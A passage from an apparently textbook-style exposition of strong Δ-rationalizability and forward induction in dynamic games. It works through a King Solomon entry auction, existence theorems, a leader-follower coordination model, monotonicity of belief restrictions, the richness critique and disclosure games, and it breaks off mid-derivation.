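In **round 2**, Ann must be certain, if Bob enters, that he will bid 1 or 2. If her value is 3, her best bid against either is 2. It earns her at least 0.25, more than the fee, so entering is better than staying out whatever Bob does, and only In-2 is left for this type.

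**Round 3.** If Bob's value is 2, he is certain that Ann's is 3 and therefore that she plays In-2. If he entered, he would pay the fee and earn nothing in the auction, so he stays out. If his value is 1, he now knows that Ann never bids 3, so a bid of 2 would lose him money, which rules out In-2. He may still enter and bid 1 if, for example, he thinks it 99 per cent likely that Ann's value is 2 and she stays out, and 1 per cent likely that her value is 3 and she plays In-2.

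**Round 4.** If Ann's value is 2, she is certain that Bob's is 1, so she expects him to stay out or play In-1. Entering and bidding 1 earns her 2 if he stays out and $0.25-e$ if he plays In-1. Both are better than staying out, and a bid of 2 would earn her nothing in the auction, so only In-1 is left for this type.

**Round 5.** Ann now enters whatever her value is. If Bob's value is 1, he can earn at most 0 in the auction and would have to pay the fee, so he stays out too.

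| Round | Ann, value 3 | Ann, value 2 | Bob, value 2 | Bob, value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | Out, In-1, In-2 | Out, In-1, In-2 | Out, In-1, In-2 |
| 2 | In-2 | Out, In-1, In-2 | Out, In-1, In-2 | Out, In-1, In-2 |
| 3 | In-2 | Out, In-1, In-2 | Out | Out, In-1 |
| 4 | In-2 | In-1 | Out | Out, In-1 |
| 5 | In-2 | In-1 | Out | Out |

Ann gets the object, nobody pays the fee and there is no auction.

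### What the result depends on

The auction never takes place, but its rules determine the outcome. Suppose the planner broke ties with a fair coin, so that somebody always got the object. If Ann's value was 3 and she expected Bob to bid 1, she would earn 1 by bidding either 1 or 2, so In-1 would survive for her. Bob could then expect her to bid 1, and if his value was 2, he could enter and earn $0.5-e$ by bidding 1 himself. The planner instead withholds the object after half of all ties, which makes 2 Ann's only sensible bid.

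The fee has to be positive, because otherwise Bob would lose nothing by entering an auction he expects to lose. It also has to be below 1/4. With a higher fee, Ann might stay out even when her value is 3, because she expects a tie at 2.

Forward induction matters in round 2. Suppose Ann's value is 3 and she is initially certain that Bob will stay out. Under the weak procedure, she may believe anything if he enters, including that he will bid 3. She then expects to earn nothing whatever she bids, so she may plan to bid 1. If Bob's value is 2 and he expects this, he does best to enter and bid 1. Both plans survive every round of the weak procedure, so Ann and Bob could tie at 1. The strong procedure excludes this because Ann must keep believing that Bob is rational even after he enters.

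The planner also relies on what Ann and Bob know about each other. Without any restrictions, Ann could stay out with a value of 2 because she feared that Bob also had a value of 2 and would bid 2. Bob could enter with a value of 1 because he expected her to stay out, and he would then get the object. The two certainty requirements prevent this. The five rounds never use the requirement that the other two types consider both values possible.

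This takes a lot of reasoning. If Ann's value is 2 and Bob's is 1, and they stop after three rounds of reasoning, Ann may still stay out and Bob may still enter, so the object can go to the wrong person. The experiments with outside options do not suggest that a planner can count on five rounds.

### Why some strategies always survive

The existence theorem applies to every finite game in which Δ has the form it has here. For each payoff type $\theta_i$, choose any nonempty set $P_{\theta_i}$ of probability distributions over the opponent's payoff types. Let $\Delta_{\theta_i}$ contain every belief system whose initial belief about the opponent's type belongs to that set:

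$$\Delta_{\theta_i}=\{\mu_i:\ \operatorname{marg}_{\Theta_{-i}}\mu_i(\cdot\mid\varnothing)\in P_{\theta_i}\}.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the start of the game, $\Theta_{-i}$ is the set of the opponent's payoff types, and "marg" means the part of the belief that concerns those types. The theorem then guarantees that every payoff type of every player has at least one surviving strategy.

The proof is by induction on the rounds. Every type has a strategy before the first round. Suppose every type still has one after round $n$. Take any type $\theta_i$ and any distribution $p$ in $P_{\theta_i}$. For each type of the opponent, pick one strategy that this type still has after round $n$, and assign that pair of type and strategy the probability that $p$ assigns to the type. This defines an initial belief $\beta_0$ that has the required distribution over types and assigns probability 1 to the pairs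 that remain after round $n$.

The player also needs beliefs at information sets that $\beta_0$ rules out. We can construct these from a list of reserve beliefs. The first, $\beta_1$, gives positive probability to every round-$n$ survivor and to no other pair. The second, $\beta_2$, does the same for the survivors of round $n-1$, and so on until $\beta_{n+1}$, which gives positive probability to every pair in the game. At each information set, the player takes the first belief in the list $\beta_0,\beta_1,\dots,\beta_{n+1}$ that gives positive probability to reaching that set, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

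This gives a belief system with the three properties we need:

- It obeys Bayes' rule. The player moves to a later belief in the list only after something that had probability zero under the current one.
- It strongly believes the survivors of every round up to $n$. If some round-$m$ survivor can reach an information set, the player never has to go further down the list than the belief built from round-$m$ survivors. That belief and all the earlier ones put their whole weight on pairs that survived round $m$.
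- It belongs to Δ, because Δ restricts only the distribution of types under the initial belief.

In a finite game, every belief system has a sequential best reply, including this one. $\theta_i$'s best reply to it survives round $n+1$, and since $\theta_i$ was arbitrary, every type still has a strategy after that round. A finite game has finitely many pairs to eliminate, so the procedure stops, and the remaining pairs are the solution.

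Battigalli's proof, which also covers infinite games, relies on the same observation. Δ restricts the probabilities of the opponent's types, and strong belief restricts which strategies can go with them. The two requirements cannot conflict as long as each type has at least one strategy left. In the King Solomon game, for example, if Ann's value is 2, she must be certain that Bob's is 1. The procedure changes what she expects Bob to do if he has that value, but he always has at least one strategy left.

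The guarantee covers even types that the opponent considers impossible. For example, if Bob's value is 2, he assigns zero probability to Ann's value being 2, yet she has a surviving strategy with that value. The theorem holds under all three rules of belief revision, because the list determines what the player would believe after learning any fact about the opponent's type and strategy, and these beliefs satisfy even the strictest rule.

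In the simplest case, beliefs are unrestricted and $P_{\theta_i}$ contains every distribution. Δ then contains every belief system, and the procedure is ordinary strong rationalizability, which Schipper and Zhou note is nonempty in every finite game. At the other extreme, $P_{\theta_i}$ may contain a single distribution derived from a common prior. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that, with two players, the procedure is then the same as applying Pearce's original procedure to the game with that prior.

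These cases include a large part of applied work. Battigalli and Prestipino observe that most applied models of asymmetric information restrict beliefs only by fixing the probabilities that players initially give to the unknown facts. The theorem does not promise a precise prediction, though. Without restrictions, the King Solomon game has a solution in which either person may get the object. (How the predicted outcomes change as the restrictions on types become tighter is a separate question, which the case of a leader and informed followers will answer.)

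### Infinite games

The proof used finiteness to ensure that a best reply exists and that the procedure stops. In an infinite game, a belief may have no best reply. The elimination may also never end, and then every round may leave some strategies even though none survives all the rounds. Similarly, each of the intervals (0, 1), (0, 1/2), (0, 1/3), … contains numbers, but no number belongs to all of them.

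Battigalli rules out both problems with one condition on Δ and another on the game. Δ is *regular* if, for each player, it restricts only initial beliefs about the opponent's type, and the set of belief systems it allows is nonempty and closed. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Requiring a probability of at least 10 per cent gives a closed set, but requiring a positive probability does not, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive but converge to zero. The restrictions in the King Solomon game require positive probability, so they are not regular, but this causes no problem because the game is finite. In an infinite game, an analyst can require a small minimum probability instead.

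Battigalli's definition also gives all payoff types of a player the same allowed beliefs, whereas Ann's allowed beliefs in the King Solomon game depend on her value. (In their 2007 paper, Battigalli and Siniscalchi use the word "regular" for something else. There it means that Δ consists of a nonempty closed set of beliefs for each information set. Those sets may restrict beliefs about behaviour, so regularity in this sense does not guarantee a solution.)

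The condition on the game starts from payoffs that are continuous, so that a small change in types or actions changes them only a little. The game is *simple* if, in addition, the set of payoff types is compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded, and one of the following holds:

- The set of actions is finite, though the game may go on for ever.
- The set of actions is compact, the game has a fixed number of stages, and players have only finitely many options at every stage before the last.

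All finite games are simple. Infinitely repeated games with finitely many actions per period are also simple if players discount the future. Discounting makes payoffs continuous, because what happens in the distant future hardly affects them. The duopoly with unknown costs is simple if output has an upper limit, because the firms choose only once. The exchange between two artists whose abilities can be any number from 0 to 1 is simple too.

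In a simple game, the set of all pairs of type and strategy is compact, and so is the set of belief systems that a regular Δ allows. Every belief system has a best reply, and best replies are *upper hemicontinuous*, meaning that if a sequence of types and beliefs converges along with best replies to them, the limiting strategy is a best reply for the limiting type and belief. The limit of a sequence of survivors is therefore a survivor, so each round leaves a compact set.

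The argument about types works as before, so no round eliminates all the strategies of any type. The strategies that remain for a given type after each round form a nested sequence of nonempty compact sets, so at least one strategy survives every round. Battigalli also proves that under these conditions every strongly rationalizable strategy is weakly rationalizable. The exception that arose when Ann had no strategies left cannot occur.

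A signaling game is not simple if the sender can choose from a continuum of messages, as in the job-market model when workers can choose any length of education. Bargaining over a sum that the players can divide in any proportion is not simple either, nor is a market in which one firm chooses any output and a second firm responds.

An ultimatum game shows what goes wrong. Ann offers Bob any share of a dollar, and he accepts or rejects. Suppose she is certain that he accepts every offer above 30 cents and rejects the rest. She then has no best offer, because she could lower any offer above 30 cents slightly and still expect him to accept. Bob's strategy set is also not compact. If he accepts only offers above 30 cents under one strategy and only offers above 30.1 cents under another, his responses still differ for some offers. Battigalli measures the distance between strategies by the largest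 difference in response to any offer, so these two are as far apart as any two strategies can be, and Bob has infinitely many strategies this far apart from one another. Battigalli adds that the expected payoff is undefined for some beliefs and strategies.

A first-price auction in which bidders can name any amount has only one stage, but it violates continuity, because a bidder who raises a tied bid by a tiny amount becomes certain to win. Allowing only whole cents makes each of these games finite, so that the first theorem applies, if the amounts are bounded, the number of stages is fixed and there are finitely many types. Where neither theorem applies, a solution may still exist, but the analyst has to prove this for the particular model.

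### When Δ restricts more than this

A restriction on beliefs about types can leave the solution empty if it also applies after a move. Suppose Δ requires Ann, if her value is 3, to consider both of Bob's values possible throughout the game and not just at the start. After round 3, Bob might still enter only if he values the object at 1. If he enters, Ann must therefore be certain in round 4 that his value is 1. Δ forbids this if her value is 3, so she then has no strategy left. In round 5 Bob has no allowed beliefs, because he must be certain that her value is 3 if his is 2, and must consider it possible if his is 1. He therefore has no strategy left at either value.

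The proof fails here because it requires choosing the reserve beliefs freely, and Δ restricts that choice. The original restrictions let Ann change her mind about Bob's value when he enters.

Restrictions on behaviour can interfere with the choice of $\beta_0$. Suppose that, if Ann's value is 2, Δ also requires her to think it at least 10 per cent likely that Bob will enter. The first five rounds go as before, since entering is still her best choice in round 4. But then Bob never enters, and in round 6 Ann must be certain of this, so she has no allowed belief if her value is 2.

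The requirement to consider every value possible had no effect in the first five rounds, but it now eliminates more strategies. In round 7 Bob has no allowed belief if his value is 1, because he must consider it possible that Ann's is 2, and no strategy is left for that value. In round 8 the same happens to Ann if her value is 3, because she must consider it possible that Bob's is 1. Ann then has no strategies left for any value, so a single doubt about Bob's behaviour, held by only one type of Ann, is enough to make the solution empty.

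The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and many restrictions that violate it still leave a solution. Suppose that Ann, if her value is 2, must remain certain that Bob's is 1 even after he enters. This restricts her beliefs after a move, but the five rounds and their result stay the same, because in every round a Bob who values the object at 1 might have entered. An artist could also be required to think that the other artist might have the lowest ability and propose a swap. That restriction concerns behaviour, but it causes no conflict because the procedure never eliminates this combination of ability and action. Some restrictions on what a receiver infers from a message also leave a solution, as in the disclosure game that Battigalli analyses.

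For restrictions outside the theorem, the analyst therefore has to check in each round whether every player still has a belief system in Δ with strong belief in the survivors so far. Battigalli notes that existence can be proved for a wider range of restrictions in specific models.

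## A leader and informed followers: when tighter restrictions do narrow the outcomes

Restrictions that concern only initial beliefs about payoff types always leave a solution in finite games, and tightening them never adds an outcome. By contrast, making Ann pessimistic about Bob's behaviour added an outcome that the unrestricted procedure had excluded. A model of leadership shows how a restriction on initial beliefs about payoff types works and how much it can contribute to a prediction.

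### The model

Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, study a leader and $n\ge 2$ followers. Each of them decides whether to make an effort, which could mean working hard on a project or joining an attack on a currency. A player who makes no effort gets 0. A player who makes one gets

$$\theta + A - 1,$$

where $\theta$ measures how favourable the conditions are and $A$ is the share of the other $n$ players who also make an effort. The leader knows $\theta$, which can be any real number, and moves first. The followers see her choice and then choose simultaneously. Each follower also has a private signal $x=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, independent across followers. A larger $\sigma$ means less precise signals.

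The players do best if everybody makes an effort exactly when $\theta$ is positive, since each then gets $\theta$. They may still fail to do so, because a player who makes an effort can lose if others don't. With two followers and $\theta=0.2$, a leader whom nobody joins gets −0.8, and the only follower to join her gets −0.3.

The restriction set Δ restricts only the players' beliefs about conditions and signals, not what they expect each other to do. A follower with signal $x$ initially believes that $\theta$ is normally distributed around $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the other followers' signals are normally distributed around $\theta$ with the same standard deviation. The leader knows $\theta$ and believes that the followers' signals are distributed around it in this way. The followers' signals are treated as payoff types, although they do not affect payoffs directly.

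### The rounds of elimination

If $\theta$ is below 0, the leader makes no effort, because effort would earn her at most $\theta$. Followers who see her make an effort therefore conclude that $\theta$ is at least 0. If $\theta$ is above 1, she makes an effort even if she expects nobody to join her. A follower with a high enough signal joins her even if he expects the other followers to stay out.

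Followers with slightly lower signals can then count on those with high signals to join, so they also join. The leader can also count on some support, so she makes an effort at values of $\theta$ somewhat below 1. Each further round lowers both thresholds.

To find where this stops, suppose that followers join only if their signals are above $\bar x$, and consider a follower whose signal is exactly $\bar x$. If everybody joined, he would get $\theta$. Each follower who stays out costs him $1/n$. He is indifferent if the value of $\theta$ he expects, knowing that it is positive, equals his expected loss from followers with lower signals:

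$$\bar x+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\bar x/\sigma)}{\Phi(\bar x/\sigma)}\;=\;\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac12\,\Phi(\bar x/\sigma).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor $\tfrac12\Phi(\bar x/\sigma)$ is the probability that another follower has a lower signal. If the left side is larger for every $\bar x$, the elimination continues through all signals and every follower joins. Otherwise it stops at the largest solution.

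Kyriazis and Lou call the left side the signalling effect and the right side the miscoordination effect. Noise strengthens the signalling effect, because a follower with an imprecise signal learns more from the leader's choice. For example, if there are two followers, one with a signal of 0 expects $\theta$ to be about $0.8\sigma$ after seeing effort. The other has a lower signal with probability 1/4, which lowers the first follower's expected payoff by 0.125. If $\sigma=0.1$, the first follower expects $\theta$ to be only 0.08, so he may stay out. If $\sigma=0.18$, he expects 0.144 and joins.

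The main result is a critical noise level $\hat\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above it, only one strategy profile survives, in which the leader makes an effort exactly when $\theta>0$ and every follower copies her. If $\sigma$ is at or below it, the leader may make no effort at some positive values of $\theta$, and followers with low signals may refuse to join her. The critical level is about 0.17 for two followers and rises towards 0.34 as their number grows.

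| Noise $\sigma$ | Highest signal at which a follower may refuse to join | Highest $\theta$ at which the leader may make no effort |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.18 | none | 0 |

The risk of failure disappears abruptly between the last two rows. Below $\hat\sigma$, failure is possible but not certain, because the efficient strategies survive at every noise level.

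This reverses the usual finding in global games, which are coordination games where players receive slightly noisy signals about a common state, that the prediction typically becomes unique as the noise vanishes. In an extension, Kyriazis and Lou let the leader observe only a noisy signal too. Several outcomes again survive if the noise in the leader's signal and the noise in the followers' signals shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio. If both are large enough, the prediction is unique but not fully efficient. Having a leader who is merely better informed than her followers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unique prediction.

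### Why they did not use equilibrium

Economists usually analyse such games by looking for equilibria in monotone strategies, where a player makes an effort if and only if her information is good enough. This game has exactly one such equilibrium whatever the noise, and it is the efficient one. That does not prove that the leader always succeeds, because there may be other equilibria in more complicated strategies, which are hard to characterize. Kyriazis and Lou use Δ-rationalizability because its surviving strategies set bounds on all equilibria. If $\sigma$ is above $\hat\sigma$, the efficient profile is therefore the only equilibrium of any kind.

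Earlier work on currency crises, which focused on monotone strategies, found that a large, visible trader makes small traders more aggressive. In this model, however, a visible trader with well-informed followers may not attack, even when conditions justify an attack.

They also considered interim sequential rationalizability, Antonio Penta's version of the weak procedure for games with Harsanyi types. They preferred Δ-rationalizability because it is consistent with Harsanyi's approach and requires less notation, and they noted that both concepts give the same results here. The first round shows why. A normal distribution gives positive probability to $\theta$ being above 1 and to its being below 0, so every follower gives positive probability to both of the leader's choices. Neither choice can surprise him, so Bayes' rule determines his beliefs about her. The strong and weak procedures differ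 only in what players believe after a surprise, so they coincide in this game.

### Tighter restrictions on types give fewer outcomes

If we drop the restriction on beliefs about $\theta$ and the signals, the prediction becomes much weaker. A follower who sees the leader make an effort may then believe that $\theta$ is barely positive and that nobody else will join, whatever his signal. The leader may therefore do either thing at any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. With two followers, the restriction for $\sigma=0.1$ shortens this interval to the part between 0 and 0.30, and the restriction for $\sigma=0.18$ removes it. (More precise signals are not a tighter restriction. The restrictions for two noise levels contain different beliefs, and neither is a subset of the other.)

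Battigalli and Catonini show in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* that in finite games such restrictions can only narrow the outcomes. Let Δ restrict only exogenous beliefs, that is, initial beliefs about payoff types. Write $S^{k}(\theta)$ for the strategy profiles that survive $k$ rounds without restrictions when the players' payoff types are $\theta$, and $S^{\Delta,k}(\theta)$ for those that survive with Δ. Let $\zeta$ assign to each strategy profile the path of play it produces. Then for every round $k$ and every $\theta$,

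$$\varnothing\neq\zeta\big(S^{\Delta,k}(\theta)\big)\subseteq\zeta\big(S^{k}(\theta)\big).$$

The theorem compares a restriction on beliefs with no restriction. According to the paper, the proof is easy to adapt to a comparison between a tighter restriction and a looser one.

The result holds for paths but not for strategies, as the main example shows. Ann has payoff type $x$, $y$ or $z$ and chooses left or right. Bob sees her choice but not her type. He answers left with $a$ or $b$, and right with $c$, $d$ or $e$. Ann's payoff comes first.

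| Ann's type | left, $a$ | left, $b$ | right, $c$ | right, $d$ | right, $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| $y$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| $z$ | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without restrictions the elimination takes five rounds:

1. Type $x$ never goes right, because left always gives her more.
2. After right, Bob therefore rules out $x$, so he never answers with $e$.
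3. Type $y$ went right only in the hope of $e$, so she now goes left.
4. After right, Bob is certain of $z$ and answers with $c$.
5. Type $z$ would now get 0 from going right, so she goes left too.

All types go left, and Bob may answer with $a$ or $b$. If Ann went right, he would answer with $c$.

Now suppose Δ requires Bob to be certain at the start that Ann's type is $z$. In round 1, type $x$ again drops right. Bob can now answer right with $d$ or $e$ only if right would surprise him, in which case he expects $z$ to go left and answers left with $a$. That answer gives $z$ her highest payoff of 3, so $z$ drops right in round 2, while Bob rules out $e$ as before. In round 3, $y$ drops right because $e$ is gone. After round 2, only $y$ could still go right, so in round 3 Bob answers right with $d$. He expects $z$ to go left and answers left with $a$.

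The restriction rules out one of the two possible paths, left followed by $b$, and leaves only left followed by $a$. Yet Bob's only surviving strategy is one that the unrestricted procedure eliminated. His response to right depends on which type is the last to stop choosing right, and the restriction reverses the order in which $y$ and $z$ stop. The change in his response doesn't affect the path because no type chooses right by the end of the procedure.

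### Sketch of the proof

The two procedures can disagree about behaviour off the path, so one cannot simply compare their surviving strategies round by round. Battigalli and Catonini instead construct a chain of procedures between them. Procedure $k$ runs the first $k$ rounds without restrictions and imposes Δ from round $k+1$ on, so procedure 0 is strong Δ-rationalizability. If the unrestricted elimination takes $K$ rounds, the first $K$ rounds of procedure $K$ yield exactly the unrestricted solution. The proof therefore only needs to show that no step along the chain loses a path. In the example, Bob's final answer to right is $d$ in procedure 0, $c$ or $d$ in procedure 1, and only $c$ from procedure 2 on.

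Take two neighbouring procedures. Call them P and Q, where P imposes Δ one round earlier. The proof establishes two claims together, by induction on the rounds from the point where P and Q separate:

- Every strategy that survives a round of P has a counterpart, for the same payoff type, that survives the same round of Q. Both make the same choices along the paths that P still allowed one round before.
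- Every strategy that survives a round of Q has a counterpart, for the same payoff type, that survived the previous round of P. Both make the same choices along the paths that Q still allowed one round before.

P's set of paths is thus at least as small as Q's, but P is never more than one round ahead.

For the first claim, we start with a strategy that survives the next round of P and a belief system that makes it optimal. We replace each of the opponents' strategies in that belief system with its counterpart in Q and keep their types. The probabilities of types and of P's paths stay the same, so the new beliefs still satisfy Δ. The strategy also earns the same expected payoff along those paths.

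Leaving P's paths does not become profitable under the new beliefs, even though opponents in Q may react differently off those paths. Every best reply to the new beliefs survives in Q, and by the second claim it leads only to paths that P allowed one round before. Our strategy does just as well on those paths, because it was optimal under the old beliefs. Once we adjust its choices off those paths, it is also a best reply to the new beliefs and survives in Q. The proof of the second claim is similar, with the roles of P and Q exchanged.

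Two steps require Δ to restrict only exogenous beliefs. One replaces strategies with their counterparts, which could violate a restriction on expected behaviour. The other concerns beliefs after an unexpected move, when P and Q may lead a player to different conclusions about types. If Δ restricted these conclusions, it could allow one and rule out the other.

A second example in the same work shows that the theorem can fail when Δ restricts later beliefs about types. Ann has type 0 or 1 and can either stay out and get 0.5 or go in. If she goes in, Bob chooses among three replies.

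| Ann's type | in, $\ell$ | in, $c$ | in, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Without restrictions, Bob never chooses $r$, so Ann's type 1 stays out. If Ann goes in, Bob therefore concludes that she is type 0 and chooses $\ell$, so type 0 goes in. If Δ requires Bob to be certain of type 1 whenever Ann goes in, he chooses $c$ and both types stay out, which type 0 never does without the restriction.

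### When the analyst does not know the priors

The loosest restriction on exogenous beliefs is no restriction at all, so the unrestricted solution contains exactly the paths that can arise under some restriction of this kind. An analyst who does not know the players' priors can run the procedure once, without restrictions. If it rules out a path, that path cannot arise under any priors, shared or not.

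The result also covers what players believe about each other's beliefs. Battigalli and Catonini add to each payoff type a label that does not affect payoffs, and give each labelled type its own initial belief about the others' labelled types. This turns the game into one with Harsanyi types. The theorem still applies because the labels alone do not change which strategies survive, and fixing each type's initial belief is a restriction on exogenous beliefs. The proof requires finitely many types, but Battigalli and Catonini conjecture that the result extends to infinite type sets and infinitely long games under suitable continuity conditions.

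This theorem settled an open question in mechanism design. Suppose each of $N$ bidders values an object at her own private information plus $\gamma$ times the sum of everyone else's. If $\gamma$ is above $1/(N-1)$ and the bidders all move at once, a planner who does not know their beliefs cannot even approximately implement any rule that depends on their information. Müller showed in 2016 that a planner can come arbitrarily close to an efficient allocation for almost every $\gamma$ if bidders move in sequence and reason by forward induction. He used the procedure without belief restrictions, and because strong belief is not monotone, it was unclear whether the mechanisms would still work if the bidders had particular beliefs about each other's information. The theorem implies that they do, since the planner cares only about the path of play.

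The unrestricted solution is less useful to an analyst who wants to know what would happen after a deviation. In the three-type example, Bob's only response to right under this solution is $c$, but he responds with $d$ if he starts out certain of $z$.

### The richness critique

The theorem allows any initial beliefs about payoff types, but it assumes that everybody agrees on which types are possible. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, examine how much depends on this assumption. They consider richness, a condition that game theorists often impose to relax assumptions about what players know. A set of payoff types is rich if, for each of a player's payoff types and each of her strategies, another payoff type makes that strategy conditionally dominant and leaves the other players' payoffs unchanged. A strategy is conditionally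 dominant if it is a player's best choice at every point in the game that can be reached while she follows it, whatever the others do.

With a rich set of types, strong rationalizability gives exactly the same strategies as interim rationalizability, which assumes only that players initially have common belief in rationality, so forward induction rules out no further strategies. This strengthens Battigalli and Siniscalchi's earlier result for players who are initially certain of the payoffs but willing to revise that belief.

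The game with the outside option worth 3 shows why. Suppose Ann might have payoffs that make going in and choosing S dominant for her, although Bob initially gives this probability zero. If she goes in unexpectedly, he may conclude that she has these payoffs and choose S. If Ann has her original payoffs and fears this response, she stays out. Under richness, every strategy is dominant for some possible payoffs, so a surprised player can no longer rule out any plan as irrational.

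The proof combines two results. Penta and Yi-Chun Chen had shown that, under richness, no concept sharper than interim rationalizability is robust to small changes in the players' initial beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that strong rationalizability is robust to such changes if the set of possible payoffs stays fixed. Under richness, strong rationalizability therefore cannot be sharper than interim rationalizability.

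They take this as an argument against assuming richness in games played over time, because the assumption makes it largely pointless to model the order of moves. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, likewise finds richness too demanding for many applications. Wang's results, which hold for any set of possible payoffs, confirm that strong rationalizability robustly sharpens the weak version, but not under richness. Wang proposes relaxing only the assumptions about payoffs that are in doubt.

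Richness fails when the players commonly know something substantial about each other's payoffs. In the King Solomon mechanism, richness would require a possible type of Bob who strictly prefers to enter and bid 3 whatever Ann does. If everybody knows that neither player would willingly overpay, no such type exists, and Ann can still infer that Bob will not bid 3. But a particular inference can fail even if the set of types is far from rich. In the outside-option game, one unusual type of Ann is enough to make staying out a possible outcome again. An analyst who relies on forward induction therefore needs to check which payoffs would explain a surprising move differently, and whether the players rule those payoffs out.

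The result about leaders and followers is less exposed to this problem. Suppose we add a leader who enjoys effort even when conditions are bad, and followers initially give her probability zero. Effort still doesn't surprise them, since an ordinary leader makes an effort when $\theta$ is above 1, so they update by Bayes' rule and continue to give the unusual leader probability zero.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also show that forward induction can be sensitive to tiny disagreements about which payoffs are possible. In their example, Ann can stop the game and get 2, or pass the move to Bob. If she passes, she can get at most 2, and only if Bob passes the move back. If everybody agrees on these payoffs, passing can be rational for Ann, so Bob reasons as in the dollar game and ends the game himself. Ann therefore stops at once.

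Now suppose that stopping is worth slightly less than 2 to Ann, while Bob is certain that everybody agrees it is worth slightly more. If Ann passes, Bob thinks she is irrational, so he may pass too, expecting her to blunder at her last move. Ann knows how Bob sees the game and may pass hoping that he will do this, so the game can now continue past her first move however small the disagreement is. Backward rationalizability, under which a surprised player can treat the unexpected move as a mistake, still predicts that Ann stops at once.

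The example depends on a tie between Ann's payoff from stopping and the best payoff she can hope for by passing. If stopping were clearly better or worse, a small disagreement would not change whether Bob can explain her move.

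## Disclosure and job-market signals: restricting what a receiver may infer

In many economic models the outcome depends on what an uninformed player infers from a move, so an analyst may want Δ to restrict those inferences. The theorems about initial beliefs over payoff types then no longer apply. Such restrictions can be surprisingly powerful, and can also leave no solution, even in very simple signaling games, where an informed sender moves once and an uninformed receiver responds.

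### Silence about quality

In a disclosure game that Battigalli analyses, the sender's type is high or low, and she can either prove it or stay silent. The receiver then states an estimate $a$ of the probability that her type is high. He loses $(1-a)^2$ if it is high and $a^2$ if it is low, so he does best to state the probability he believes. The sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible, whatever her type.

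Δ places no restriction on the sender's beliefs and only one on the receiver's. If the sender stays silent, the receiver must assign positive probability to the low type, though that probability may be as small as one in a million. Battigalli calls this receiver "mildly skeptical".

| Round | High type | Low type | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prove or stay silent | prove or stay silent | at least 0, below 1 |
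| 2 | prove | prove or stay silent | at least 0, below 1 |
| 3 | prove | prove or stay silent | 0 |

In round 1 the receiver's estimate is 1 after proof of the high type, 0 after proof of the low type, and below 1 after silence. In round 2 the high type knows that proof earns her 1 and silence earns her less, so she proves her type. The low type may still prove her type or stay silent, because she loses nothing by proving it if she expects silence to lead to an estimate of 0 too. In round 3 only the low type might still be silent, so the receiver is certain that a silent sender is low, even though he initially gave that a probability of only one in a million.

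Without the restriction, nothing is eliminated after round 1. The high type may stay silent if she is certain that silence leads to an estimate of 1, and the receiver may give that estimate if he expects only high types to be silent. Mild skepticism excludes only this estimate, and the later eliminations follow from that.

Δ has to require the receiver to give the low type positive probability after silence. If it requires this only at the start, he may expect the low type to prove her type and the high type to stay silent, so his estimate after silence can still be 1. All the strategies that survived without restrictions then survive.

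Round 3 also relies on forward induction. A receiver may start out certain that the sender's type is high and that she will prove it, so silence surprises him. Under the weak procedure, he could then estimate her type at 0.9, and a low type could hope for that. Under the strong procedure, he must attribute the silence to a type that might sensibly have chosen it, and only the low type fits.

The result is less robust than it looks, because the amount of skepticism it requires depends on the cost of proof. If proof costs the sender 0.01, a high type who expects an estimate of 0.995 after silence prefers to stay silent. Mild skepticism allows that estimate, so silence remains possible for both types and the argument fails at its first step. To restore the argument, Δ would have to require the receiver to assign the low type a probability above 1 per cent after silence.

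*Rationalization in Signaling Games* (Battigalli, 2006) extends the result to any finite number of types. Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, and she can state that its quality is at least some number. She faces a ruinous fine if the statement is false, but she may legally understate the quality. The buyer's action equals the quality he expects, and the seller wants that action to be high. After "at least $k$", the buyer must assign positive probability to quality $k$.

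Round 1 removes false statements. In round 2 the buyer believes what he hears, so he estimates the quality at 4 if he hears "at least 4" and lower if he hears anything else. In round 3 a seller whose product has quality 4 therefore says "at least 4". In round 4 the buyer concludes that "at least 3" means exactly 3, since a seller with a better product would have claimed more. The same two steps then repeat for quality 3 and quality 2, and after eight rounds the buyer takes every statement to describe the worst product it allows. Each extra quality grade adds two rounds, so twenty grades require forty, which is a demanding assumption about the buyer's reasoning.

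Economists already knew this unravelling from equilibrium analysis. In the usual model, with one state of mind per payoff type, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the buyer never believes a false statement leads to full disclosure. Battigalli shows that this can fail in a richer type space. In his example, the buyer has two possible states of mind. In the first, he assumes the worst quality a vague statement allows, and in the second, he spreads his belief evenly over all the qualities it allows. The seller is certain that she faces the first kind of buyer, so she reveals her quality exactly. The second kind would react too generously to a vague statement, but he never hears one. This is an equilibrium, and it even satisfies mild skepticism. Strong Δ-rationalizability excludes the generous reaction, because the buyer must consider which seller could still have made the statement.

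### A receiver who trusts silence

With two types again, the reverse restriction requires the receiver to be certain after silence that the sender's type is high. He must also give the low type positive probability at the start. He may think, for example, that low types are honest and will admit their type.

In round 1 the receiver gives an estimate of 1 after silence. His belief is coherent because both types of sender may still do anything, so he can expect the low type to prove her type. In round 2 the sender knows that silence earns 1. The low type would get 0 by proving her type, so she stays silent. The high type gets 1 either way, so she may prove her type or stay silent.

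In round 3 the receiver has to be certain at the start that a low type will stay silent. Let $p>0$ be the probability he gives to the low type, and $q$ the probability that the sender is of the high type and stays silent. Bayes' rule requires
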